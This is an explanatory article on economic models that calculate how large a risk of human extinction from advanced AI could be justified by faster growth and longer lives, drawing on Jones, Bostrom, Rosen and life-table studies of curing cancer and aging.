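# Calculating an Acceptable Risk of Catastrophe from the Lives a Technology Might Save

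## The question and the parts of the calculation

Some technologies could lengthen many lives but could also, if they went wrong, end all of them. Of these, economists and philosophers have analyzed advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the most detail. AI might speed up cures for cancer and heart disease and even slow aging, but leading researchers in the field warn that it might also cause human extinction. In a small literature, researchers try to calculate how large a chance of catastrophe such benefits would justify.

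The calculation produces one number, the acceptable-risk cutoff, which is the probability of catastrophe at which using a technology and forgoing it have equal expected value. By the calculation's standard, a risk is worth taking if it is below the cutoff but not if it is above. The risk considered is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Most of the models simplify this by assuming that everyone dies at once.

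### Forty years, or sixty with a risk

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live, and that a new technology would give them 60 if it worked but kill all of them immediately if it failed. If x is the probability of failure, using the technology gives (1 − x) × 60 expected years, and forgoing it gives 40. The two are equal when 1 − x = 40/60, so the cutoff is a one-third risk of failure. At a risk of 20 percent, people could expect 48 years, a gain of eight, while at 50 percent they could expect 30, a loss of ten. The numbers come from a deliberately modest case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a working paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when, if ever, to launch AI far more capable than people.

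Anyone who thinks a one-in-three chance of killing everybody is far too high a risk to take to give each person 20 more years of life has to reject at least one of the five parts of the calculation.

One part of the calculation is the baseline, which is what would happen to death rates and other risks without the technology. If ordinary medicine would raise the 40 years to 50 anyway, the cutoff would fall to one sixth. If people faced a 10 percent chance of dying at once in some other disaster that the technology would prevent, they could expect only 36 years without the technology, and the cutoff would rise to 40 percent.

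The cutoff also depends on how much the technology would lengthen life. If it gave people 80 years in place of 40, the cutoff would be 50 percent, and if it gave them 400, the cutoff would be 90 percent. Only the ratio of the two lifespans matters, so doubling both leaves the cutoff unchanged.

We can calculate the cutoff without knowing the probability of catastrophe, then compare the two. Two people can agree that the cutoff is one third and still disagree about whether to go ahead with the technology, if one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 50. A high cutoff therefore supports going ahead only if there is an estimate of the risk to compare with it.

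The calculation also depends on how lives are valued and whose lives count. The example counts every year of life equally, whether near or distant, good or bad, and assumes the sixtieth year adds as much as the first. It leaves out everyone not yet born.

### Death rates and expected utility

A mortality rate, or hazard, is the chance of dying per year. If it is the same at every age, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 1 percent a year gives 100 years, and the example's 40 and 60 years correspond to 2.5 percent and about 1.7 percent. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, make this assumption in their simplest model and call it unrealistic. Several of the AI models use it because it shortens the algebra. Under this assumption, halving mortality doubles life expectancy, but it adds far less in real populations because death rates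 climb steeply with age.

Utility is the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for someone, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability. For gambles on life and death the sum is short. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, showed that only the difference in utility between living and dying affects the choice, so that one may set the utility of death at zero. The expected utility of a gamble is then the chance of surviving it times the utility of the life that follows. Let U₀ stand for expected lifetime utility without the technology, and U₁ for expected lifetime utility with it, provided that nothing goes wrong. The two options break even when (1 − x) × U₁ = U₀, which gives

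x* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

This is the general form of the cutoff, and the 40-or-60 example is the case where utility is the number of years. Most of the disagreement in the literature is about what to use for U₀ and U₁.

The formula shows the main reason why longer life and greater wealth give such different answers. Suppose lifetime utility is the number of years times the utility of each year. If the technology only adds years, the yearly utility cancels. For example, 40 good years divided by 60 good years is two thirds, however good each year is. If the technology only makes people richer, the yearly utility does not cancel, and the result depends on how much better a rich year is than an ordinary one. People who already find an ordinary year very good have a lot to lose in a catastrophe and little to gain from more wealth.

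### Putting a price on a year of life

Economists start from what people pay for safety to estimate how good an ordinary year is. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay to reduce small risks of death, per expected death avoided. The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. In Rosen's illustration, 1,000 people each face an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death. At the department's VSL, each would pay $14,200 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one death would be avoided.

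Much of the evidence comes from wages. Rosen drew on an earlier study of workers in dangerous occupations, who earned about $4 more a week, in 1968 dollars, for each additional 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident. That is $200 over a 50-week year. Dividing by 0.001 gives $200,000 per life, or $630,000 in 1986 dollars. Rosen acknowledged that this estimate was uncertain. The sampling error alone was a quarter of the estimate, and studies that measured risk by industry instead of occupation produced values up to five times as high.

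The VSL is a price for small risks and becomes unreliable when applied to large ones. Scaled up to a one-in-three chance of death, the official American figure would imply that a person would pay $4.7 million to avoid the risk, which is more than most people will ever own. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* calls seeking a single number misguided, especially if the amount people will give up depends on the size of the change in risk. The models of acceptable catastrophe avoid the crudest form of this mistake by using the VSL only to set the value of life today, and an assumed utility function to evaluate the large gamble. The difficulty remains in the choice of utility function, where it is harder to see.

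Dividing the VSL by the number of years a person has left gives the value of a life-year, or one more year of life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which models faster growth and longer lives against the risk of extinction, starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per life-year. It puts annual consumption per person in the United States at around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Dividing the Department of Transportation's VSL the same way gives $355,000, or nearly nine years of consumption.

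Plain division also ignores interest, which makes a large difference. Rosen spread the $630,000 over a 42-year-old's remaining 32 years. At zero interest, the yearly value was $19,660, a little less than the workers' average earnings of $20,800. At 8 percent, it was $58,330, or 2.8 times earnings. So the "six" in Jones's model is a reasonable choice from a wide range.

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by how good it is, so ten years with a weight of 0.7 count as seven. Bostrom's formula for the cutoff can include these weights. If the technology in the opening example also made each year twice as good, people would be comparing 120 quality-adjusted years with 40, and the cutoff would rise from one third to two thirds.

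### Curvature and discounting

The curvature of utility, usually written γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as one has more of it. A higher γ means more caution. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit, but above 1 utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and Jones's value of six for a life-year, a year at today's living standard has a utility of 6, doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. A technology that offered unlimited wealth but no extra life would then justify a risk of at most one in seven, even in an economy that would otherwise never grow. At γ = 1, the same technology would justify any risk short of certain death.

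Some models also give each extra year of life less value than the one before. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, 60 years are worth only 22 percent more than 40, and the cutoff in the example drops from 33 percent to 18. People may well feel this way about their own lives, but this can't be observed directly in any market for small risks, so the models have to assume how value rises with length.

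The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits get less weight than present ones. At 3 percent, a benefit 50 years away counts for less than a quarter of the same benefit today. Rosen observed that the risk of death has the same effect, since people give less weight to a future they may not live to see. When both rates are constant, they add up. In the example, a life with a mortality rate of 2.5 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent is worth 1/0.055, or about 18.2 present years. With the lower mortality rate, it is worth 21.4. Discounting lowers the cutoff from 33 percent to 15 percent, because the catastrophe would strike now and most of the added years lie far off. Bostrom warns that a model that already includes death rates should not also raise the discount rate to reflect the chance that people die before the benefit arrives, since that would count the same risk twice.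 The discount rate in such a model should reflect only pure time preference, which is caring less about something merely because it comes later.

### Whose lives count

In this literature, the person-affecting view holds that only effects on people who already exist count. On this view, extinction is bad because everyone alive would lose their remaining years.

On the impersonal view, people who might exist later count too, so the loss from extinction includes all of their lives. Those people could outnumber the living many times over.

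Even if only living people count, the result depends on how their deaths are added up. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two differ, and that a model built on this instinct could give lower cutoffs. The opening example implicitly makes the same assumption as Jones's model.

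### From dangerous jobs to dangerous growth

Economists began to value small changes in the risk of death in the 1960s, when environmental problems and a growing medical sector gave them practical reasons to. One group of studies, mostly of wages, looked at risk in a single period that a worker either survives or does not. Another looked at risk over a whole life. In Rosen's paper, which combined the two approaches, the value of removing a danger at some age is the discounted value of everything the person stands to enjoy from that age on.

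Distant dangers therefore weigh less than present ones. A 42-year-old who values removing a present risk at $630,000 per expected death would value removing the same risk four years ahead at only $436,600. Rosen also found that the more easily higher yearly consumption can substitute for extra years of life, the less people will pay to live longer. The paper assumes that people hold annuities, so that the savings of those who die early support those who live on. This assumption fits ordinary accidents much better than catastrophe, because if everyone dies, there are no survivors to receive the savings.

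Robert Hall and Charles Jones used the trade-off between richer years and more years to explain why Americans spend so much on health. In their basic model, a society divides its income between consumption and health care, health care raises life expectancy, and lifetime utility is life expectancy times the utility of a year. The best division depends on the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending goes up by 1 percent, and the percentage by which the utility of a year rises when consumption goes up by 1 percent. The second percentage shrinks quickly as people grow richer. A third car adds little, while another year to enjoy what one has is as welcome as before. The health share of spending should therefore rise with income. In the United States it rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, and Hall and Jones projected an optimal share of more than 30 percent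 by the middle of this century.

The historical record doesn't show whether this explanation is right, because expensive new treatments and badly designed insurance could also push spending up. Hall and Jones reply that the share of spending that goes to health has risen in virtually every advanced country, under very different ways of organizing care, and that societies choose whether to invent and use expensive treatments. They also note that their main result would hold even if lifetime satisfaction rose much less than in proportion to lifespan. An acceptable-risk cutoff is more sensitive to this assumption, and the same change nearly halved the cutoff in the square-root example.

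Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, turned the argument on economic growth itself. If rich people value additional years so highly, they should also become reluctant to endanger the years they have. The working version, Jones (2013), begins with what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" theory of growth. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually yields an idea that raises consumption by some percentage g, but with a small probability π it kills the people who tried it. For small gains, research is worth doing as long as

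g > π/(1 − π) × v,

where v is the value of a life-year in years of consumption. With v at 6 and a 2 percent gain in consumption at stake, the largest acceptable π is about 0.33 percent. When γ is 2, a doubling of consumption raises v from 6 to 13, and the largest acceptable π falls to 0.15 percent. The odds of disaster have not changed at all in the meantime, yet a rich enough generation stops the research. Jones's phrase for this is that "safety is a luxury good".

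Jones's fuller model lets scientists choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that reduce mortality. If γ is high enough, scientists and workers shift toward saving lives, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. Across a range of plausible inputs, its long-run growth rate averages 56 percent of the feasible rate. If γ is lower, the shift goes the other way. The threshold is about 1.3, given how strongly health spending appears to reduce deaths. The evidence on whether γ is above that threshold is mixed. Jones cites two studies that followed the value of life over time and found that it rose roughly twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of about 2. A survey that compared results across many studies found that it rose more slowly than income. The health share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, which supports a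 high γ, though Jones grants that other causes could explain that trend.

In the Russian roulette model, the danger is to years of life but the reward is consumption, so people become more cautious as they get richer. When a technology cures diseases, the reward is also years of life, and the case for caution is much weaker, at least for those who count only people already alive. Published cutoffs for advanced AI range from below 1 percent to 97 percent because their inputs differ. The low end comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), where the reward is faster growth and γ is above 1. The high end comes from Bostrom's simplest model, where the reward is more than a thousand years of additional life.

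## Jones's model: faster growth and longer lives against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones builds one model in which AI's only benefit is faster growth and another in which it also lowers death rates. People value life and money in the same way in both, so comparing the two shows how much the longer lives matter. In a later set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls the underlying choice "the Oppenheimer Question". In this scenario, AI will raise economic growth to 10 percent a year if nothing goes wrong, but there is a small chance that it will kill everyone. The question is how large that chance can be before people should refuse.

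### Growth alone

In the growth-only model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI before turning it off for good. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a probability δ (delta) of extinction. Growth of 10 percent is five times the American average of the past 150 years, and Jones chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. To keep the algebra short, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at the moment of decision. If humanity survives, consumption per person then stays constant forever. If society never uses the AI, consumption stays at today's level.

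Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves a probability of e^(−δT) that humanity survives. Expected utility is that probability times the utility of the higher consumption. It is largest when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a life-year, in years of consumption, to someone who consumes c. This is the Russian roulette rule from Jones's earlier work in continuous form. At today's v of about six and a δ of 1 percent, one more year of AI means a 1 percent chance of losing years that are each worth six years of consumption. That loss equals 6 percent of consumption, while the AI adds 10 percent, so society should keep it running. As people get richer, v rises. When it reaches ten, another year of AI costs as much as it brings, and society should turn it off.

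The rule doesn't depend on the size of the population or the discount rate, because more people or a longer future would increase the harm of extinction and the value of higher consumption in the same proportion.

Jones calculated the best length of use for three values of γ:

| Curvature of utility | Years of AI use (δ = 1%) | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use (δ = 2%) |
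|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With γ at 1, v grows only with the logarithm of consumption. It has to rise from six to ten before people should stop, which requires them to become about 55 times as rich (e⁴ ≈ 55). American income per person has risen only about 18-fold since 1870. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, so v reaches ten when consumption has risen 57 percent.

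Doubling the yearly risk, δ, to 2 percent cuts g/δ to five. A life-year is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. δ is unknown, and with logarithmic utility, raising it from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent is enough to change the answer from 40 years of AI to none. Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent values as "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off.

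The 33 percent is the total risk under the best plan, which differs slightly from the highest acceptable risk. Over the 40 years, the utility of a year rises from 6 to 10. If people had to accept or reject that whole gain in a single gamble, they would break even at a risk of 40 percent. The best plan stops before reaching that risk because its last years of growth are barely worth the risk they add. The plan raises expected utility by 12 percent with γ at 1, but by only 1.4 percent with γ at 2, so the cautious society would lose very little by never using the AI.

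The result is also sensitive to the value of a life-year. The Department of Transportation's figure implies a v of nearly nine. With v at nine, logarithmic utility and a δ of 1 percent, the best plan lasts ten years and has a total risk of just under 10 percent. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a newer estimate of American consumption, $56,000 per person, with the same $10 million for a life. Spread over 40 years, the $10 million makes a life-year worth about 4.5 years of consumption. The best plan then lasts 55 years, its total risk is 42 percent, and even a δ of 2 percent no longer rules the AI out. With equally reasonable inputs, the well-known one-in-three risk could therefore have been about one in ten or more than two in five.

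The assumption that the economy stands still without AI also favors taking the risk. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper for readers outside economics, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. It also spreads the risk over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best length of use falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from 31 percent to 14. With γ at 2 or 3, society should no longer use the AI at all.

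Because v rises with consumption, rich and poor people should choose differently. Suppose γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent, which an average American should refuse. Someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their consumption, and would do best to run the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of 10 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their consumption, and should refuse even a yearly risk of 1 percent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

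The formula gives implausible results for very poor people, however. With γ at 2, the utility of a year reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700, which implies that anyone who lives on less would be better off dead. With γ at 3, that threshold is about $11,100. Very many people live on less than either amount and plainly want to go on living. Jones notes, following Rosen, that a life-year should be worth at least as much as the year's consumption, but the formula does not ensure this. It fits the Americans whose wages and safety choices were used to calibrate it, and gives no sensible cutoff for many of the other people whom extinction would kill.

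### The ceiling on utility

Jones's richer model replaces the choice of how long to use AI with a single decision to use it or not. The risk δ is now a one-time risk. With that probability, everyone dies as soon as the AI starts. Otherwise growth jumps to 10 percent a year and stays there, while without AI consumption grows by 2 percent a year. In this notation, the general formula for the cutoff is

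δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

U is the sum of the utility of everyone alive in each future year, with less weight on later years. Without AI, the weight falls by 2 percent a year. One percentage point of that is the death rate, and the other is the rate of time preference minus the birth rate.

The case of γ = 2 is simple enough to work by hand. The utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. The 7 is the ceiling, and 1/c is the shortfall, the amount by which people miss the ceiling because their consumption is finite. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a stream of 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 percent a year as the economy grows, so in total it subtracts 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. That gives

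U(no AI) = 350 − 25 = 325.

With AI, the shortfall shrinks by 10 percent a year and subtracts only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. So

U(AI) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7,

and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

Greater wealth can at most remove the shortfall of 25, and growth of 10 percent removes two thirds of it. Some economists have discussed a singularity, in which AI drives consumption to infinity in a finite time. Jones models the extreme case where this happens immediately. Infinite consumption removes the whole shortfall, which raises U(AI) to 350 but the cutoff only to 7.1 percent. With γ at 3, the cutoff rises from 1.9 to 2.6 percent. In the Stanford article, Jones says that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

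When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the cutoff for a singularity is 100 percent. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics works with γ above 1. But a ceiling far above the life people already have does little to lower the cutoff. In Jones's calculations, the ceiling is 6 + 1/(γ − 1), which is 7 when γ is 2 but 106 when γ is 1.01, where the cutoff for a singularity is still 93 percent. Jones's tables include no values of γ between 1.01 and 2, but at 1.5 the same formula puts the ceiling at 8 and gives cutoffs of 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for a singularity.

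Growiec and Prettner also find, in their own scenarios of an AI takeover, that the case for caution fails only if utility has no upper limit.

One objection is that the ceiling follows from the assumed shape of the utility curve and has never been observed. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person today could live better than an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago, because better medicines and other products are now available. New products might therefore raise the ceiling. If AI immediately doubled it from 7 to 14, and it stayed at 7 without AI, the cutoff for a singularity would rise from 7 percent to 54 percent. A society confident that AI would bring wholly new kinds of goods could thus reject Jones's low cutoffs for growth while accepting a γ of 2.

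### Adding longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones represents this by halving the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. With the model's constant death rate, that doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

The lower death rate cuts the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. A stream of 7 a year is now worth 7/0.015 = 466.7. The shortfall subtracts 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7, which leaves

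U(AI) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent, about six times as high as with growth alone. The full set of Jones's cutoffs is:

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

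When γ is 2 or 3, almost all the acceptable risk comes from longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff with γ at 2 would still be 26 percent. Raising growth to 10 percent adds about three percentage points, and a singularity adds one more.

For the same reason, the value of a life-year matters much less here than in the growth-only model. With γ at 2, raising that value from six to nine lowers the cutoff for fast growth alone from 4.9 percent to 3.4 percent, while reducing it from six to 4.5 raises the cutoff to about 6 percent. With the death rate halved, the cutoff is 28 percent at a value of nine and 30 percent at 4.5. The utility of a year nearly cancels out, as in the 40-or-60 example.

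Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds little utility once utility nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility. A summary by Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series in which Jones presented the paper, describes the tradeoff as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

In the simplest case, people face a constant yearly extinction risk δ on top of an ordinary death rate m. A person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. An AI that added 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk a year but took 0.5 points off the ordinary death rate would leave everyone safer. In Jones's slides, it makes no difference whether a person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

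Houlden's summary applies the idea to the growth-only model. If the AI makes the population grow by n a year, the rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n), so each percentage point of population growth offsets one percentage point of extinction risk. With γ at 2, δ at 1 percent and n at 0.5 percent, the best length of use rises from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk from 4 percent to 10. If n is at least as large as δ, another year of AI is always worth it, so society would never turn the AI off, even though extinction becomes certain if it runs long enough. Houlden compares this to a well-known problem with maximizing expected value, which is that someone who does so would bet the world again and again at even odds, provided that each win slightly more than doubles total welfare.

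The extinction risk and the lower death rate both affect people's chances of survival, but the risk comes at the start and the benefit builds up over decades. If γ is 2 and people accept a one-time risk right at the cutoff of 29 percent, their chance of being alive in 50 years is 55 percent, compared with 61 percent without AI. It takes 68 years for the lower death rate to make up for the initial risk. The calculation breaks even only because of the benefits after that, when people in the model are still dying at a rate of half a percent a year but real people who are adults today would be very old.

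The result also assumes that the death rate falls as soon as the AI starts. If the cures took 20 years to arrive, the cutoff would drop from 29 percent to 23. It would drop to 21 percent if the cures came at once but ordinary medicine was going to lower the death rate to 0.8 percent anyway. Each of these changes is modest, but they could easily occur together.

### Giving the future more weight

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the cutoff if AI brings only wealth, but raises it steeply if AI also brings longer lives. The rise may seem surprising, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from living.

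The 29 percent cutoff is the same whether the model counts only people already alive or all future generations, because the formula uses only the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate. Jones sets that difference at 1 percent. If births are left out and the discount rate is 1 percent, U covers only people already alive, as on the person-affecting view. If the birth rate is 1 percent, which exactly replaces the people who die without AI, and the discount rate is 2 percent, U covers all future generations.

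Jones next lowers the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate to −0.45 percent, which is possible only if births count. With a birth rate of 1 percent, the discount rate is 0.55 percent. If a singularity brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, the cutoff falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, and from 2.6 percent to 0.9 percent when γ is 3. Even ordinary growth would bring distant generations close to the ceiling on utility, so the singularity would do little for them, while extinction would prevent them from ever living. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate net of births and deaths approaches zero.

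With the death rate halved, the cutoff for a singularity rises from 30 percent to 91 percent when γ is 2, and from 27 percent to 91 percent when γ is 3. The arithmetic for γ = 2 shows why. Without AI, the weight of future years falls by 0.55 percent a year, and U is about 1,230. With AI, deaths fall to 0.5 percent a year while births stay at 1 percent, so the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever. That growth nearly offsets the discounting, so the weight of future years falls by only 0.05 percent a year, and U is 7/0.0005 = 14,000.

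The 91 percent cutoff therefore comes mostly from extra people, and only secondarily from longer lives. After a thousand years of such growth, the population would be almost 150 times as large. The cutoff is also very sensitive to the discount rate. With the same birth rate, a discount rate of 1 percent gives a cutoff of 52 percent, and a rate of 0.7 percent gives 72 percent. As the rate approaches 0.5 percent, the cutoff approaches 100 percent. If only people already alive count, the discount rate can't usefully go below zero, and with γ at 2 the cutoff can't go above 52 percent.

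Jones recognizes the worry about a permanently growing population, and answers it with an example in which growth eventually stops. The same number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed number of years at a constant utility, and there is no discounting. Doubling lifespans eventually doubles both the population and total welfare, so a utilitarian, who maximizes the total, would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 percent. In a similar example from an earlier draft by Jones, a million births a year and a death rate of 1 percent sustain 100 million people, and halving the death rate raises that to 200 million. The cutoff in that example is only close to 50 percent, because the population takes time to grow.

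The example shows that a long future doesn't by itself make the acceptable risk small. A catastrophe would prevent every later generation from living, but a successful technology would lengthen the lives of every later generation, so the loss and the gain both grow with the number of generations. This result assumes that the number of births stays the same. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, doubling lifespans would halve the number of births. The same number of people would be alive in any year, with the same total utility. A utilitarian who counts years of life without regard to who lives them would then see no gain from longer lives, and the acceptable risk would fall from 50 percent to zero.

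### The revised model and Jones's own reading

Jones revised the longevity model before the paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The version that Houlden summarizes has two discount rates, one that people apply to their own later years and one that society applies to the welfare of later generations. The working paper used a single rate for both, so giving more weight to future generations also meant giving more weight to the later years of each life.

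Suppose that people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year and that the annual death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The value of a life then rises from 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years to 1/0.015 = 66.7. If consumption adds nothing further, the cutoff is 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent. The working paper's cutoffs also approach 25 percent as γ rises, because the ceiling then limits the value of extra wealth to almost nothing. If people didn't discount their own lives at all, the cutoff would be 50 percent, as in the steady-state example.

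In the 2025 slides, Jones summarizes the paper with three cutoffs. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk is 33 percent. With γ at 2 or 3, the cutoff for faster growth alone is 2 percent or less, lower than the 4.9 percent in the working paper's table with γ at 2. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff is 25 percent even with γ at 3, and Jones adds that this holds if the social discount rate falls to zero. So concern for future generations no longer raises the cutoff above 90 percent, but it doesn't lower it to a cautious level either. Houlden explains that later generations will be rich in any case, so giving them more weight through lower discounting mainly raises the value of the world without AI.

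Jones states that the working paper is meant to show how the acceptable risk of extinction changes with the assumptions. He does not conclude that society should accept a 25 percent risk, or judge whether to shut AI down. In the Stanford article, he cautions that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations. He lists investment in safety among the paper's omissions. If such work can reduce the danger, it may be best to wait, even when the present risk is below the cutoff. On Jones's account, the calculation applies once waiting can no longer make AI safer.

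## How many years would cures for cancer and aging add?

Jones's 29 percent cutoff depends on AI adding 100 years to life expectancy. In real populations, curing cancer would add only about three years, and halving the death rate at every age would add about eight.

### Curing cancer

A cure for cancer would add little to life expectancy because cancer kills mostly older people, and those it saved would later die of something else. Someone who survives cancer at 75 soon faces a high risk of heart disease, stroke or dementia. Demographers call this problem competing risks.

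To estimate the gain from a cure, researchers start with a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age. They remove cancer deaths, leave all other death rates unchanged, and recalculate life expectancy. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, did this for Germany with 2014 data. Life expectancy at birth would rise by 3.25 years. People already alive would gain less, an average of 2.66 years (from 39.11 remaining years to 41.77), because older people have fewer years left to gain. If AI brought this cure and nothing else, the cutoff would be 6.4 percent, or about 5 percent with years discounted at 3 percent.

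Estimates for other rich countries are similar. Gandjour cites gains of 3.6 years for girls and 4.1 years for boys born in the Netherlands, and two to three years for newborns in the United States. Three years is therefore a reasonable round figure, though all these estimates use data more than ten years old.

*Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has more recent data, but only for cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69, in 185 countries. These are half of all cancer deaths worldwide, but preventing every one of them would raise world life expectancy by only 1.16 years. Age-adjusted cancer death rates in this age range are similar in Western Europe and West Africa, at 138 and 124 per 100,000 people a year. Preventing those deaths would add 1.63 years in Western Europe but only 0.63 in West Africa, because people there are much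 more likely to die of other causes.

Past progress against cancer has had a similarly small effect. Between 1980 and 2024, Spain's age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by about 30 percent, and life expectancy rose by 9.0 years for men and 8.1 for women. Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues (2026) attribute only 0.62 years of the men's gain and 0.80 years of the women's to the fall in the cancer death rate (*Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates*).

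An average gain of three years can still mean a large gain for each person saved. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects that cancer will kill 30.7 million people in the United States from 2030 to 2064, and that they will lose 380 million years of life. That is about 12 years per death. Since about one American in five dies of cancer, the average over the whole population is roughly two and a half years per person.

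The life-table method assumes that causes of death are independent, as *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy*, which uses the same method, explains. In reality, they are often correlated. Smokers, for example, have a high risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so a smoker cured of cancer would probably die sooner than the life table implies. Three years may therefore be a slight overestimate.

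### Why halving the death rate adds only eight years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described a regularity that limits what cures for diseases can do. After early adulthood, the death rate rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In modern populations the increase is about 9 percent a year, so the death rate doubles about every eight years:

h(x + 8) ≈ 2 × h(x),

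where h(x) is the death rate at age x.

The death rate doubles with every eight years of age, so halving it at every age would give people the death rate of someone eight years younger. A 68-year-old would face the risk that a 60-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer.

In a simple population that follows this rule and has a life expectancy of 78 years, halving all death rates would raise life expectancy to 86. A 40-year-old would gain 7.6 years and an 80-year-old about 4.5. For comparison, actual American life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, according to *The US life expectancy rebound* (2026).

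The rule also explains the cancer estimates. A disease that causes a fifth of deaths at every age lowers life expectancy by 2.6 years, and one that causes a quarter lowers it by 3.3 years. Cancer causes roughly a fifth to a quarter of deaths in rich countries.

Even cutting the death rate by 90 percent at every age would add only 27 years, and cutting it by 99 percent would add 53. To add 100 years, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by a factor of about 5,500.

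Jones gets 100 extra years from just halving the death rate because nobody in the model ages, with or without AI. A constant death rate of 1 percent a year is about the rate of a 60-year-old, so people in the model have a 60-year-old's risk of dying for as long as they live. If they are alive after 50 years, they can still expect to live another 100. Halving the rate gives them the risk of a 52-year-old, which they also keep for life.

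### The cutoffs recalculated

The effect on the cutoff is large. The figures below are a rough recalculation and don't appear in Jones's paper. They use Jones's formula with γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, and change only the number of years that AI adds to the model's life expectancy of 100:

| Years added by AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 100 (Jones's assumption) | 29% |
| 8 (death rate halved at every age) | 8.5% |
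| 3 (cancer cured) | 6.3% |
| 0 (faster growth only) | 4.9% |

On these figures, curing cancer raises the acceptable risk by less than one and a half percentage points.

But the table understates what the cures are worth to people already alive, because eight more years are worth more to someone with 40 years left than to someone with 100. A second rough calculation corrects for this by following a 40-year-old whose death rate rises by 9 percent a year. It keeps Jones's utility function and growth rates and discounts the future at 1 percent a year.

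| What AI does besides speeding up growth | Years gained by a 40-year-old | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6% |
| Prevents a fifth of deaths at every age (roughly a cure for cancer) | 2.4 | 11% |
| Halves the death rate at every age | 7.6 | 19% |
| Slows aging by half | 25 | 35% |
| Stops aging | about 520 | 66% |

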